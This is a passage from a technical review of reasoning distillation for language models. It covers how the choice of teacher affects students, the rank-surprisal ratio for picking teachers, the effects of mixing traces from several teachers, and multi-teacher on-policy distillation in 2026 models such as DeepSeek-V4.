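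The result needs some caution because Tian and colleagues belong to the team at the Chinese property company Beike that built AM-Thinking-v1. They also filtered the three sets differently, removing answers whose perplexity was above a cut-off that varied by teacher. Perplexity is low when a model predicts the text well. AM-Thinking-v1's set had the lowest average perplexity, at 2.5, compared with 2.9 for R1's and 3.0 for Qwen3's, though some of that difference may come from the cut-offs. Perplexity doesn't explain the whole ranking, since R1's set had slightly lower perplexity than Qwen3's but produced a much weaker student on AIME.

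Test problems that leaked into the training data could have raised the scores. Tian and colleagues removed questions that matched or closely resembled test problems, particularly those from AIME 2024, but such searches can miss reworded copies. A leak would probably have helped all three students, because they trained on the same questions. It is therefore more of a reason to doubt the 84.3% score than the ranking of the teachers, which was the same on AIME 2025, with wider gaps.

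The students' answers also differed in length. On AIME 2024, AM-Thinking-v1's student averaged about 15,300 tokens per answer, Qwen3's 13,500 and R1's 11,900, and their accuracy followed the same order. Part of what the best student learned may have been to reason for longer on hard problems. But length alone doesn't ensure accuracy, since R1's student wrote the longest answers on LiveCodeBench, averaging about 30,700 tokens, and scored lowest.

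### Eleven teachers and five students

A comparison of three teachers with one student can't show whether the best teacher depends on the student. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested 55 teacher-student pairings. Eleven teachers answered the same 5,000 maths problems, and the same five base models were trained on each teacher's answers. Yang and colleagues repeated this with three separate sets of answers from every teacher. The table gives average accuracy on four maths benchmarks for eight of the teachers and three of the students.

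| Teacher | Parameters | Teacher's own score | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 30B | 92.3 | 77.2 | 26.7 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 235B | 91.2 | 71.8 | 22.0 | 26.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671B | 91.1 | 77.1 | 28.1 | 29.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120B | 88.3 | 66.7 | 15.2 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 4B | 87.3 | 76.8 | 28.2 | 33.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 32B | 85.2 | 77.4 | 27.1 | 33.0 |
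| Qwen3-8B | 8B | 82.5 | 74.6 | 26.5 | 34.2 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 14B | 72.7 | 54.1 | 14.5 | 18.2 |

The highest-scoring teacher was not the best choice for any of the five students. Choosing a bad teacher hurt results far more than choosing a slightly imperfect one. For Qwen3-14B, the four best teachers were within 0.6 points of one another, but QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, were more than 10 points apart. Yang and colleagues suggest that weak teachers, such as Qwen3-4B-Thinking, can be ineffective for strong students. Their results hardly support this, since that teacher was among the four best for the largest student.

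Trace length complicates the comparison. The teachers' average trace lengths ranged from 2,552 to 13,145 tokens, so 5,000 examples from one teacher could contain five times as much text as 5,000 from another. Yang and colleagues also cut off answers at 32,768 tokens, and they suspect that this is why Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored no higher than its 30-billion-parameter relative. Qwen3-235B-Thinking wrote the longest traces of the six teachers they examined more closely. Students trained on these traces may have written longer answers and reached the limit more often, which would make the model look like a worse teacher than it is.

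Shorter traces are not always easier to learn from. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compares two Qwen3-8B teachers with almost the same accuracy, one of which had also learned to be concise. The student learned from the teacher's token probabilities during RL rather than through SFT. Its accuracy was 56.88% with the concise teacher and 58.96% with the other, perhaps because the concise teacher skipped steps that a smaller model needs. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) reviews earlier work showing that very small students can do badly with long traces, which is one reason to mix long and short ones.

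Developers have seen similar results in pre-training. According to *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral trained a better student with Mistral Small 3.1 as the teacher than with the larger and more capable Mistral Medium 3. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports that making the teacher larger, or training it for longer, can make the student worse.

### Familiar text and new information

Traces close to what the student would write anyway are easy to learn but add little, while very different traces contain more new material that the student may be unable to absorb. Yang and colleagues measure unfamiliarity by surprisal, the −log p that a token adds to the SFT loss. The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's average surprisal on each teacher's traces before training and its accuracy after training on them.

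| Teacher | Average surprisal | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Magistral-Small | 0.55 | 47.6 |
| Nemotron-Super | 0.60 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.65 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 0.77 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.83 | 47.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.36 | 42.7 |

Accuracy is highest with traces in the middle of the predictability range. A developer who chose the most predictable traces would pick Magistral-Small, a model from Mistral, and lose more than 4 points of accuracy.

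The probability a student model assigns to a teacher's answers is a better guide for choosing among one teacher's answers than for choosing between teachers. Just, Ko and Jia (2025), in *The Signal is in the Steps*, divided QwQ-32B's correct answers into three groups by how probable they were under the student, a Qwen model. Training on the most probable third raised the student's score from 35.3% to 38.2%, while training on the least probable third lowered it to 32.0%. The pattern reversed across teachers, where two students assigned higher probability to Qwen3-32B's traces than to those of QwQ-32B or R1, but learned least from them.

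Just and colleagues think the problem is that the measure scores each token given the whole preceding trace. Even an odd step can become predictable once the student has read thousands of tokens in the same style. They therefore score each reasoning step using only the question and the few steps before it, and average over the steps. This ranked QwQ-32B first, matching the training results. Yang and colleagues tried a similar measure on their eleven teachers and found it barely better than ordinary surprisal, although they averaged over tokens, which gives long steps more weight.

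Yang and colleagues' own measure, the rank-surprisal ratio (RSR), also uses each token's rank. A rank of 1 means the student considers no other token more likely, and a rank of 5 means it considers four others more likely. For a whole trace,

RSR = Σₖ min(rankₖ, 100) / Σₖ surprisalₖ

where k runs over the tokens. A lower value is better. The cap of 100 keeps a few very unlikely tokens from dominating the sum, since a vocabulary can contain more than 100,000 tokens. To score a teacher, Yang and colleagues average the capped ranks and the surprisals within each trace, add up each kind of average over all the traces, and divide the first total by the second.

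One of GPT-OSS-20B's traces contains the phrase "Check no extra trick". For Qwen2.5-7B, the four tokens rank 153, 504, 18 and 1,414, and their surprisals total 32.5. The table compares this phrase with two invented ones of the same length.

| Four tokens | Capped ranks | Sum of ranks | Sum of surprisals | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Check no extra trick" | 100, 100, 18, 100 | 318 | 32.5 | 9.8 |
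| Always the student's first choice, with probability 0.9 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 0.42 | 9.5 |
| Always the student's second choice, with probability 0.2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8 | 6.44 | 1.2 |

The strange phrase and the very predictable one get almost the same poor score. The third phrase scores best because the student would probably have written something else but still ranked the teacher's word highly. Real traces mix these kinds of token, and the teachers in the table of surprisals score between 2.89 and 3.83 with Qwen2.5-7B as the student. Qwen3-8B has the lowest score and produced the best student.

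Yang and colleagues then checked how well each measure predicted the ranking of the eleven teachers. The table gives rank correlations averaged over the five students, ignoring the sign.

| Measure | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| RSR | 0.86 |
| Score based on length and words such as "check" and "perhaps" | 0.65 |
| Average rank alone | 0.59 |
| Average trace length | 0.53 |
| Average surprisal alone | 0.49 |
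| Share of correct answers | 0.33 |
| Teacher's own benchmark score | 0.23 |
| Teacher's number of parameters | 0.01 |

RSR also takes little compute. In a test with six candidate teachers and only 200 traces from each, it picked the best teacher for three of the five students and the second best for the other two. But its accuracy depends on the cap. With a cap of 50, the correlation falls to 0.70, not far above that of the simple score based on length and word counts. Yang and colleagues have no theory for why the ratio works or what the cap should be, and they tested it mainly on mathematics. A developer with a new student or subject can't be sure that a cap of 100 is still right.

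Another test takes even less compute because it needs no reasoning traces. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Weeks to Hours*, ask each candidate teacher to restate some problems in at most 100 tokens and measure the student's loss on these restatements. When they trained a student on 1,000 answers from each teacher, the teachers whose restatements had a lower loss produced better students. This need not contradict the finding that the most predictable traces are not the best. A restatement contains no solution, so the test measures only whether the teacher's language suits the student, and a teacher can use familiar language to explain an unfamiliar method.

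Jin and colleagues also report that 5,000 maths examples chosen by their method matched an earlier OpenThoughts set of 89,000. They credit their selection of problems, but QwQ-32B wrote their examples, whereas R1 wrote the larger set. Guha and colleagues found QwQ-32B to be the better teacher, so the change of teacher may partly explain why fewer examples were enough.

### When the stronger teacher is the better choice

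A strong teacher can still have an advantage in ordinary rejection sampling, because a teacher that solves more problems supplies more examples, including examples for harder problems. Many comparisons remove this advantage. Yang and colleagues took one trace per problem from every teacher, and Tian and colleagues let each teacher retry until it succeeded.

Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) restored this advantage in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*. They first repeated an earlier study that had found small students learning better from weaker teachers. That study had kept only problems that both teachers solved, and it had not compared the students' performance before and after training. When they added this comparison, they found that most of the students had got worse, so the earlier study had mostly measured which teacher did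 less harm.

Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose 15 tasks on which the teachers were far ahead of the students, and used every correct answer from each teacher. Distillation from 14-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter teachers consistently helped on 11 tasks. On eight of those, there were still signs that the smallest students did better with the smaller teacher. But where the teachers' own scores differed widely, students of the stronger teacher did as well or better. A further test suggested that this was mostly because the stronger teacher supplied more correct examples, not because its explanations were better. Most of these experiments were run only once, on small test sets, so the counts are approximate.

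The stronger teacher is preferable when it solves many more of the training problems. This criterion would have made little difference in Yang and colleagues' study, because every teacher answered between 78% and 86% of the problems correctly.

### A 72-billion-parameter teacher and unstable RL

All the SFT comparisons so far measured students before RL, and a student's accuracy at that point doesn't reliably predict its accuracy afterwards. *Plan Before Search* (Qian, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared teachers after both stages. To answer questions that need several searches, its models had to write a plan of smaller questions, then search for each answer and summarize what they found.

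Qian and colleagues compared two teachers. One was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and the other was a model with only 3 billion parameters that they had trained by RL for this task, first to summarize documents and then to plan. Each teacher supplied 4,500 traces with correct answers. Three student models went through SFT on one set or the other, followed by the same RL. The table gives their average accuracy on seven sets of questions.

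| Student | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Base | 41.4% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 45.1% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 43.8% | 45.3% |

The small teacher's advantage averaged 1.4 points, but the difference in stability was more serious. RL remained stable after SFT on the small teacher's traces. After SFT on the large teacher's traces, it collapsed in several runs for the second and third students, and their scores in the table come from the best versions saved before the collapse. So a supervised stage can prevent the collapses that search agents suffer without one, but RL can still collapse if the teacher is unsuitable.

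Qian and colleagues conclude that the students could not reliably reproduce the large model's way of writing, and so started RL from a poor position. That may be right, but the teachers differed in more than size. The small one had been trained on this exact task with the same reward that was later used for the students, while the large one was a general model. Qian and colleagues also selected the small teacher's traces for varied searches and a balance of short and long plans, but they report only filtering the large teacher's traces for correctness. A 72-billion-parameter model trained for the task might have been the best teacher.

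### Rewriting expert solutions for the student

If a teacher has useful knowledge but an unsuitable style, a developer can try to change only the style. *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (Mendes, Park and Ritter, 2026) did this with solutions written by people. Experts write for readers who can fill in gaps, so for the primes problem, an expert might write only that the primes below 20 add up to 77. A model that copies this learns to give a total without doing the additions.

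DAIL, a method from Mendes and colleagues, uses a frozen copy of the student as the teacher. The copy is given the expert's solution and writes out a full one in its own words, including the missing steps. This was not enough for models that already produce long reasoning traces, because the copy kept referring to the solution it had been given and rarely corrected itself. They therefore had the student, which was not shown the solution, propose each token. The copy accepted the token if its own probability for that token was high enough, and otherwise generated a different one.

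Rewriting brings a new fault. A copy that knows the answer is 77 may make a mistake in the additions and then write 77 anyway. To discourage this, Mendes and colleagues added a second frozen copy that sees only the expert's intermediate results, and so tends to jump from one to the next. At each token, the student minimizes

KL(student, copy with the full solution) − γ × KL(student, copy with only the results)

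where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and γ is between 0 and 1. The first term draws the student toward the full reasoning, and the second pushes it away from the jumps.

Mendes and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 417 competition problems it had failed to solve in 32 attempts. Fine-tuning on the experts' own text made the model worse on new problems, as did fine-tuning on explanations it wrote when given only the final answer. DAIL improved results on all three maths benchmarks, with larger gains when the model had many attempts. GRPO on the same problems lowered pass@k, apparently because the model learned too much from a few lucky successes.

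Mendes and colleagues also trained two Qwen3 reasoning models on 669 olympiad proofs, which an ordinary answer checker could not have graded. The trained models did about as well as the originals while using half as many tokens. Across the experiments, the largest improvement in pass@128 was 31%. They did not run RL after DAIL, so it is unclear whether examples in the student's own style also make a better cold start.

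## What happens when examples from several teachers are mixed?

Large reasoning datasets often contain traces from more than one teacher. Developers combine teachers to cover more subjects, to get correct answers to more problems, or to show the student several ways of solving a problem. The risk is that the student learns an inconsistent set of habits. "Mixing" can mean three different things:

- Several teachers answer the same questions, so the student might see the primes problem once in QwQ-32B's style and once in DeepSeek-R1's.
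- Each teacher covers its own domain, such as mathematics or code. NVIDIA's Nemotron models use a mixture of this kind.
- Long traces, with checking and backtracking, appear alongside short solutions. They may come from different teachers or from two modes of one teacher.

### A mixture that lost to the best single teacher

*Falcon-H1R* (Chaabane, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from the Technology Innovation Institute, trained by SFT on 3.1 million examples and then by RL. While designing the SFT stage, the researchers tried mixing traces from different teachers, expecting the variety to help the student generalize. When the questions came from more than one subject, such as maths and code, the student trained on the mixture had higher-entropy output and scored lower than one trained on traces from the best single teacher.

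Chaabane and colleagues suspect that the teachers' styles conflicted, but they did not test this explanation and give no figures. They also do not say whether each teacher covered one subject or all of them. Variety itself does not seem to have been the problem, since they got better results with 12 solutions per problem than with 4 or 8, and the gains were largest on the hardest problems.

A student trained on a mixture can also score lower than the best single teacher's student without any conflict between the teachers' styles. In the comparison of eleven teachers, QwQ-32B's largest student scored about 77 and GPT-OSS-120B's about 67. A student trained on an equal mix of both teachers' examples could score 72 simply because half of them came from a less suitable teacher. To show that styles interfere, an experiment would have to find that the mixture does worse than the average of the separate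 students. Higher entropy in the student does not establish interference either, since a teacher with more varied writing raises it even if the styles never clash. The Falcon result is a good reason not to dilute data from a teacher already known to be the best, but it is weaker evidence of interference.

### Long traces with short ones

*ReEfBench* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 released models on logic problems generated by a program. Each problem mixes premises such as "Rex is a dog" and "All dogs are vertebrates" with irrelevant ones, and asks whether a conclusion follows. The paper measured how many layers of inference each model's reasoning correctly reached. The table gives results on the hardest problems, which need 11 layers.

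| Model | Kind of reasoning it learned | Layers reached | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, later "thinking" release | Long | 10.5 | 16,800 |
| Qwen3-235B, later "instruct" release | Short | 10.0 | 3,400 |
| Qwen3-235B, original, long mode | Both | 8.5 | 4,100 |
| Qwen3-235B, original, short mode | Both | 5.7 | 1,000 |
| QwQ-32B | Long | 7.1 | 5,700 |
| Qwen3-32B, long mode | Both | 6.1 | 2,700 |

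As the problems got harder, the later thinking model kept writing longer traces. The original model, which had learned both short and long reasoning, stopped extending its traces much earlier. Fu and colleagues suggest that short examples make a model less likely to keep reasoning when a problem requires it, and that Alibaba separated the two kinds in its later releases for this reason.

These are finished products, however, and they differ in much more than the mixture. The later instruct release also went deeper than the original model's long mode while using fewer tokens, so better training in general may explain much of the difference. Newer training can't explain QwQ-32B's lead over Qwen3-32B, because QwQ-32B is the older model, but the two were trained differently throughout. A controlled test would train the same base model with and without the short examples.

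Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, reported a benefit from mixing in controlled comparisons. They used the 7,500 MATH training problems, with long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview and short ones from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Student models with up to 3 billion parameters did better with the short traces, while those with 7 billion or more did better with the long ones. For the small students, they proposed mix distillation, which uses one long trace for every four short ones. They also mixed traces from a 72-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter one in the same proportion. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

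| Training examples | MATH | AMC 2023 | Average of five maths tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long traces | 56.2 | 37.5 | 40.3 |
| Short traces | 61.0 | 37.5 | 43.4 |
| 20% long, 80% short | 64.7 | 45.0 | 45.9 |
| Large teacher | 57.5 | 35.0 | 39.7 |
| Small teacher | 60.3 | 27.5 | 39.4 |
| 20% large teacher, 80% small | 65.8 | 42.5 | 45.8 |

Li, Yue and colleagues write that mixing long and short traces gained more than 8 points on both MATH and AMC over long traces alone, but their table shows gains of 8.5 points on MATH and 7.5 on AMC. AMC has only 40 problems, so the gain there amounts to three problems. Short traces alone are the more informative comparison because they make up four-fifths of the mixture. The mixture beat them by 3.7 points on MATH and 2.5 points on average.

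When Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated this study, they found that distillation made most of the students worse. They also found a problem with the study's training settings. The code for mix distillation updated the student after every 20 examples, but the code for the other students did so after every two. All the students went through their data twice at the same learning rate, so those trained on mixtures received a tenth as many updates. When training makes students worse, a student with fewer updates may score higher simply because it has changed less.

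To check, Kajitsuka and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the large teacher's traces with the batch size used for the mixture. It then matched or beat the model trained on the mixture on MATH-500. They did not repeat the experiment that mixed long and short traces for the 3-billion-parameter student, so that gain may be real. But that experiment had the same mismatch in batch size. The table also shows that the large and small teachers produced almost equally good students, while the student trained on the mixture scored 6 points higher than either. The smaller number of updates is a simpler explanation for that gap than a benefit from combining long and short traces.

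An independent test found that mixing had almost no effect. Zhang, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Efficient Reasoning*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and averaged its scores on seven text benchmarks. The average was 41.8 with ordinary traces from one teacher, 42.0 with traces from two teachers and 41.4 with a mixture of lengths. The paper describes both mixtures as slightly harmful relative to a "no mixing" score of 42.8. However, that row of its table is identical, on the text benchmarks, to the row for a model fine-tuned without reasoning traces, so it is the wrong baseline. Before fine-tuning, the student scored 45.9 when asked to reason step by step. Here too, distillation itself lowered the scores, so the experiment can't show what mixing does when distillation works.

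### Weighting the teachers

Developers don't have to treat all traces equally. In *COMPACT*, a method from Cui, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *The Whole Is Greater Than the Sum of Its Parts*, four teachers answer every question. The student learns from all four traces, but the training program gives each a weight and recalculates the weights as the student changes. Each trace receives a score s, which combines three measurements:

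- how much the trace raises the student's probability for the correct answer, especially at words such as "therefore"
- how well it agrees with the other teachers' traces, judged from the student's internal representations
- how surprising the student finds its tokens, which lowers the score

The weight of trace k is then

weightₖ = exp(sₖ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / τ)

where τ controls how strongly the method favours the best trace. If the four scores are 1, 0, 0 and −1 and τ is 1, the weights are about 53%, 20%, 20% and 7%.

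With this method, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 77.2% to 82.7% on MATH-500 and from 30.3% to 46.4% on GPQA Diamond. A rival method, which trains a separate student on each teacher and averages the students' parameters, reached 81.6% and 37.9%. Cui and colleagues ran the rival methods with their original training settings, so the weighting may not account for the whole difference. Their main results also do not include students trained in the same way on each teacher alone, so they do not show whether four teachers beat the best one.

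Weighting the four teachers equally still improved on the untrained student, but by less than COMPACT did and less consistently. When Cui and colleagues removed the first measurement, the student relied more on the two less capable teachers, Qwen2.5 and Llama, and less on QwQ and the R1-distilled model. The previous section described a similar danger in choosing a teacher whose text is already predictable to the student.

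### Several teachers writing one trace

Yun, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Long-CoT Reasoning through Collaborative Stepwise Multi-Teacher Decoding*, combine the teachers within a single trace. Their method, CoRD, works as follows:

1. Three teachers read the same question and the reasoning so far, and each proposes the next step.
2. A scoring model calculates how probable the known correct answer would be after each proposal.
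3. The method keeps the four best partial traces and asks every teacher to continue each of them. This produces 12 candidates, from which it again keeps four.
4. When the reasoning is finished, the teacher that wrote the last step gives the answer.

Keeping four partial traces makes the method less likely to discard an approach that looks poor at first but works later. The teachers were QwQ-32B, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1. QwQ-32B was also the scoring model.

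Yun and colleagues compared CoRD with two simpler methods. One generates complete traces and keeps the best by the same score. The other uses GPT-5-mini to merge complete traces into one. With each method, they made traces for 817 problems and fine-tuned three R1-distilled students, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The table shows the students' average accuracy on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, which was 55.5% before this training.

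| How the traces were made | One teacher, QwQ-32B | Three teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best complete trace | 60.0% | 59.8% |
| Merge complete traces | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| Build one trace step by step | 62.4% | 65.6% |

Choosing complete traces from three teachers worked as well as choosing them from one. It didn't improve results even though more of the traces had a correct answer (85% compared with 77%), or worsen them even though the student saw different styles on different questions. Using three teachers helped only when they wrote each trace together, and the gain was about 3 points.

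The largest student reached 79.6% on AIME 2024 and 70.2% on AIME 2025, slightly above the best teacher's 78.9% and 67.9%. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, a poor teacher in the single-teacher comparisons, mostly contributed the last parts of the traces, while the other two teachers wrote more of the beginnings. Part of CoRD's advantage may come from consistency, because each teacher continues text that the others have written and a common heading marks every step. When Yun and colleagues split the steps at line breaks instead, the largest student's scores fell to 76.7% and 67.7%.

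Training on the merged traces lowered the largest student's AIME 2024 score from 71.6% to 12.7%. Although 91% of these traces had correct answers, GPT-5-mini had compressed the long reasoning into short solutions. A few hundred short examples can evidently do far more harm to a student that already reasons at length than a mixture of long examples in different styles.

### How much should mixing cost?

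Information theory sets a limit on how much harder a mixture is to predict. Suppose two teachers supply equal numbers of traces for the same questions. Let Y be the trace for a given question and T the teacher that wrote it. H stands for the entropy of a whole trace, or of the choice of teacher, measured here in bits. Then

H(Y) ≤ H(Y, T) = H(T) + H(Y | T)

The last term is the average uncertainty about the trace when the teacher is known. H(T) is the uncertainty about the teacher, which is one bit for two equally likely teachers. For an ideal predictor, not knowing the teacher therefore adds at most one bit of uncertainty over the whole trace, or about 0.69 nats, the unit of the SFT loss. Over a trace of 6,000 tokens, that is at most about 0.0001 nats per token on average.

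Mixing examples from four equally likely teachers adds at most two bits of entropy. If each teacher covers its own domain and the domain is clear from the question, the teacher is also clear, so mixing adds no entropy.

The cost is low because the beginning of a trace soon reveals who wrote it. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Heterogeneous Reasoning in Large Language Models*, write the ideal prediction as

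p(next token | text so far) = Σ_T p(T | text so far) × p(next token | text so far, T)

Suppose one teacher begins its solution to the primes problem with "Okay" 80% of the time and the other does so 10% of the time. After reading "Okay", an ideal student assigns a probability of 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or 89%, to the solution being the first teacher's. Two more tokens that are each eight times as likely to come from that teacher raise the probability to 99.8%, so the student continues almost entirely in that teacher's style.

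A mixed student could still predict traces much worse than two separate students do on average, but that would be a failure of learning, perhaps because it lacked the capacity or enough examples to recognize a style and keep to it. Likewise, one bit per trace could hardly produce a noticeable rise in entropy in Falcon-H1R, so either the student blended the styles or some of the added teachers already wrote less predictably. Qwen3 has even less to infer because the user selects the long or short mode. If the short examples did make its long traces stop early, the model must have failed to keep the two modes separate.

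The limit applies to how well a student can predict the mixed data, not to how often its solutions are correct. If one teacher's solutions are usually wrong, an ideal student of the mixture will reproduce wrong solutions about half the time.

### Mixing two search strategies

Li, Song and colleagues tested whether real models come close to this ideal. They used puzzles in which the player starts with certain resources and applies conversion rules to reach a goal. One rule might turn an A and a B into a D. A program solved every puzzle with both breadth-first search, which examines everything reachable in one move before looking two moves ahead, and depth-first search, which follows one path until it ends and then goes back.

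Li, Song and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on about 600 million tokens of breadth-first traces, depth-first traces or an equal mixture. The traces for both strategies used the same puzzles and vocabulary and were equally correct, so the experiment separates the effect of method from that of teacher quality. An answer counted as correct only if both the search and the final plan were valid.

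| Training traces | Accuracy at the end | Accuracy on harder puzzles after 200 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first | 98.8% | 71.6% |
| Depth-first | 97.7% | 86.6% |
| Both | 99.2% | 79.8% |

The mixture had no consistent disadvantage. The mixed model was slightly ahead at the end of training, but all three models were close to the maximum by then, so the middle of training is more informative. At that point, the mixed model scored almost exactly the average of the other two, which was 79.1%. It was nearly 7 points below the model trained on depth-first traces, so a comparison with the best single source would have made mixing look harmful.

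The mixed model also kept both strategies. On 94.5% of 200 test puzzles, its eight attempts included at least one correct search of each kind. Labelling each question with the strategy to use did not help, which fits the argument that the opening of a trace is enough. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, tended to favour depth-first search, as did larger models with little training. Changes of strategy in the middle of a trace disappeared as models and datasets grew.

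Most of the remaining mistakes had little to do with the mixture. In 92% of the failed searches, the first error occurred when the model had to record a position as new or recognize one it had already seen, a task both strategies require.

These traces are much tidier than those from real teachers. They contain no errors, and the two strategies become distinguishable at an exact point. Language models used as teachers can differ gradually in wording, length and reliability, and those differences may be harder for a student model to separate. The experiment shows that two methods of reasoning don't have to interfere with each other, at least when a model has enough capacity and data.

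### Theorems about several "thinkers"

In *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026) prove that finding a good predictor from mixed traces can take too much computation, even when one exists. In their model, a thinker is a fixed rule that takes a string of 0s and 1s and produces the next bit. The rule runs repeatedly on the growing string, and the last bit is the answer. All the thinkers answer every question correctly, but their intermediate bits may differ.

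Their hardness results concern rules that output 1 when a weighted sum of the last d bits is at least zero, and 0 otherwise. An efficient algorithm can learn such a rule from one thinker's traces, because every bit in a trace gives a simple constraint on the weights. Learning the rule from the answers alone is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions.

The first theorem concerns two thinkers that cover different questions. Even though the learner is told which thinker wrote each training trace, no efficient algorithm can reliably predict the answers to new questions noticeably better than guessing. In the proof, one thinker covers the questions whose answer is 0 and the other covers those whose answer is 1. The thinkers are constructed so that each one's steps reveal nothing beyond the answer on its own questions. Its steps would be informative on the other thinker's questions,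 but the training data doesn't include those traces. The problem is therefore as hard as learning without traces.

Joshi and colleagues also show that the learner can achieve high pass@k in this setting, if pass@k is judged on whole traces. The learner can train a separate predictor for each thinker and run both on a new question. One of the two traces will usually be right, but the learner can't efficiently tell which. This problem goes away if the learner can predict from a question which thinker would have covered it. Mathematics and programming questions usually look different enough for this, so the theorem is less of a concern for mixtures where each thinker covers a different domain than for datasets that combine several sources of similar maths problems.

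The second theorem concerns traces from randomly chosen thinkers without labels. Learning is also infeasible here when the number of thinkers grows with the size of the problem, even very slowly. Joshi and colleagues conjecture that two thinkers are enough to make learning infeasible, but they have not proved this. Selecting the traces of any single thinker makes learning easy again. This supports filtering traces by style as well as by correctness.

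The third theorem gives a way around the difficulty, which is to collect the traces adaptively. The learner starts with a large set of questions and answers, but no traces, and then works in rounds:

1. It chooses a small batch of questions.
2. One thinker supplies traces for the whole batch. A different thinker may do this in the next round.
3. The learner fits a predictor to the batch.
4. It gives more weight to questions that its predictors still get wrong and chooses the next batch accordingly.

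At the end, the learner combines the predictors from all the rounds, a technique called boosting. Each batch is easy to learn because it has a single style. The learner also chooses the questions, so it can get a thinker's steps on questions that thinker would not otherwise have covered. Reducing the target error tenfold requires about ten times as many questions with answers, but only a few more rounds and no more traces per round.

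These theorems are consistent with the one-bit limit, which assumes that the student has already found the best predictor. They describe worst cases for a simple kind of rule, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that worst-case results often do not reflect how hard learning is in practice. Still, the theorems rule out a general guarantee that correct traces from any set of teachers will be easy to learn from.

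### Why the experiments disagree

Researchers disagree partly because they compare mixtures with different baselines. The table below compares the scores of students trained on several mixtures with the scores of students trained on each component dataset alone. The average in the table weights the single-dataset scores by each dataset's share of the mixture.

| Mixture and student | Ingredients alone | Their average | Mixture |
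|---|---|---|---|
| 20% long, 80% short; Qwen 3B | 40.3 and 43.4 | 42.8 | 45.9 |
| 20% large teacher, 80% small; Qwen 3B | 39.7 and 39.4 | 39.5 | 45.8 |
| 20% long, 80% short; Llama 3B | 32.5 and 33.1 | 33.0 | 35.1 |
| 20% large teacher, 80% small; Llama 3B | 32.8 and 31.2 | 31.5 | 34.7 |
| Breadth-first and depth-first; Qwen 4B | 71.6 and 86.6 | 79.1 | 79.8 |

The four mixtures from Li, Yue and colleagues beat their averages by 2 to 6 points, but those students received a tenth as many updates. In the search experiment, where the amount of training was the same, the mixture scored about the same as the average. If this holds more widely, Falcon-H1R's loss to its best teacher needs no special explanation. But one artificial task is not enough to establish that, and conflicting styles, which Chaabane and colleagues proposed, could still explain the loss.

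The effect may also depend on what the additional teachers contribute. In CoRD they provided better next steps, and in ordinary rejection sampling they can provide answers to problems the first teacher failed to solve. A second teacher adds much less if it only repeats solutions to the same problems in a less suitable style. The student's size also matters, since a small model may not be able to keep the styles separate.

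The experiments that trained students on mixtures measured them after SFT, with no RL afterward. In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, a model that had learned two methods scored lower than a single-method model after SFT but higher after RL. A mixture of teachers that lowers scores after SFT could therefore still be a better cold start, provided that the teachers' examples differ in method and not just in wording.

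## How do large models of 2026 combine several teachers with reinforcement learning?

Several developers of large models now train a separate expert for each kind of task, usually with RL, and then combine the experts into one student model by on-policy distillation. The student writes its own answers, and the expert for that kind of task scores every token. This differs from the mixtures in the previous section, where the teachers wrote examples for the student to copy.

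Nearly all the published detail comes from DeepSeek, NVIDIA and the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish comparable recipes for their leading models, so outsiders can't tell whether these companies use the same method.

### DeepSeek-V4

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active for any one token. DeepSeek kept most of the training pipeline of its previous model, V3.2, but replaced the mixed RL stage entirely with on-policy distillation. In the mixed RL stage, a single model had practised many kinds of task together.

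DeepSeek first trains a separate expert for each domain, such as maths, coding or following instructions. It gives the base model supervised fine-tuning on examples from the domain, then applies RL using GRPO with rewards designed for that domain. DeepSeek also trains separate experts for short, long and very long reasoning by changing the length limit and the penalty for long answers during RL. Where no simple program can check an answer, the model grades answers against written criteria, and RL improves both its grading and its answers.

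More than ten experts then teach one student. For R1, DeepSeek had instead merged abilities by fine-tuning the base model again on text from a partly trained version. It now argues that on-policy distillation avoids the performance loss that often comes with mixed RL or with averaging the experts' parameters, but gives no figures to support this.

NVIDIA, which uses a similar method, gives a more specific reason. As the number of task types grows, each RL update includes fewer problems of each type. The model gets less practice at each, and the developers find it harder to balance them.

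### The examples behind Nemotron 3 Ultra

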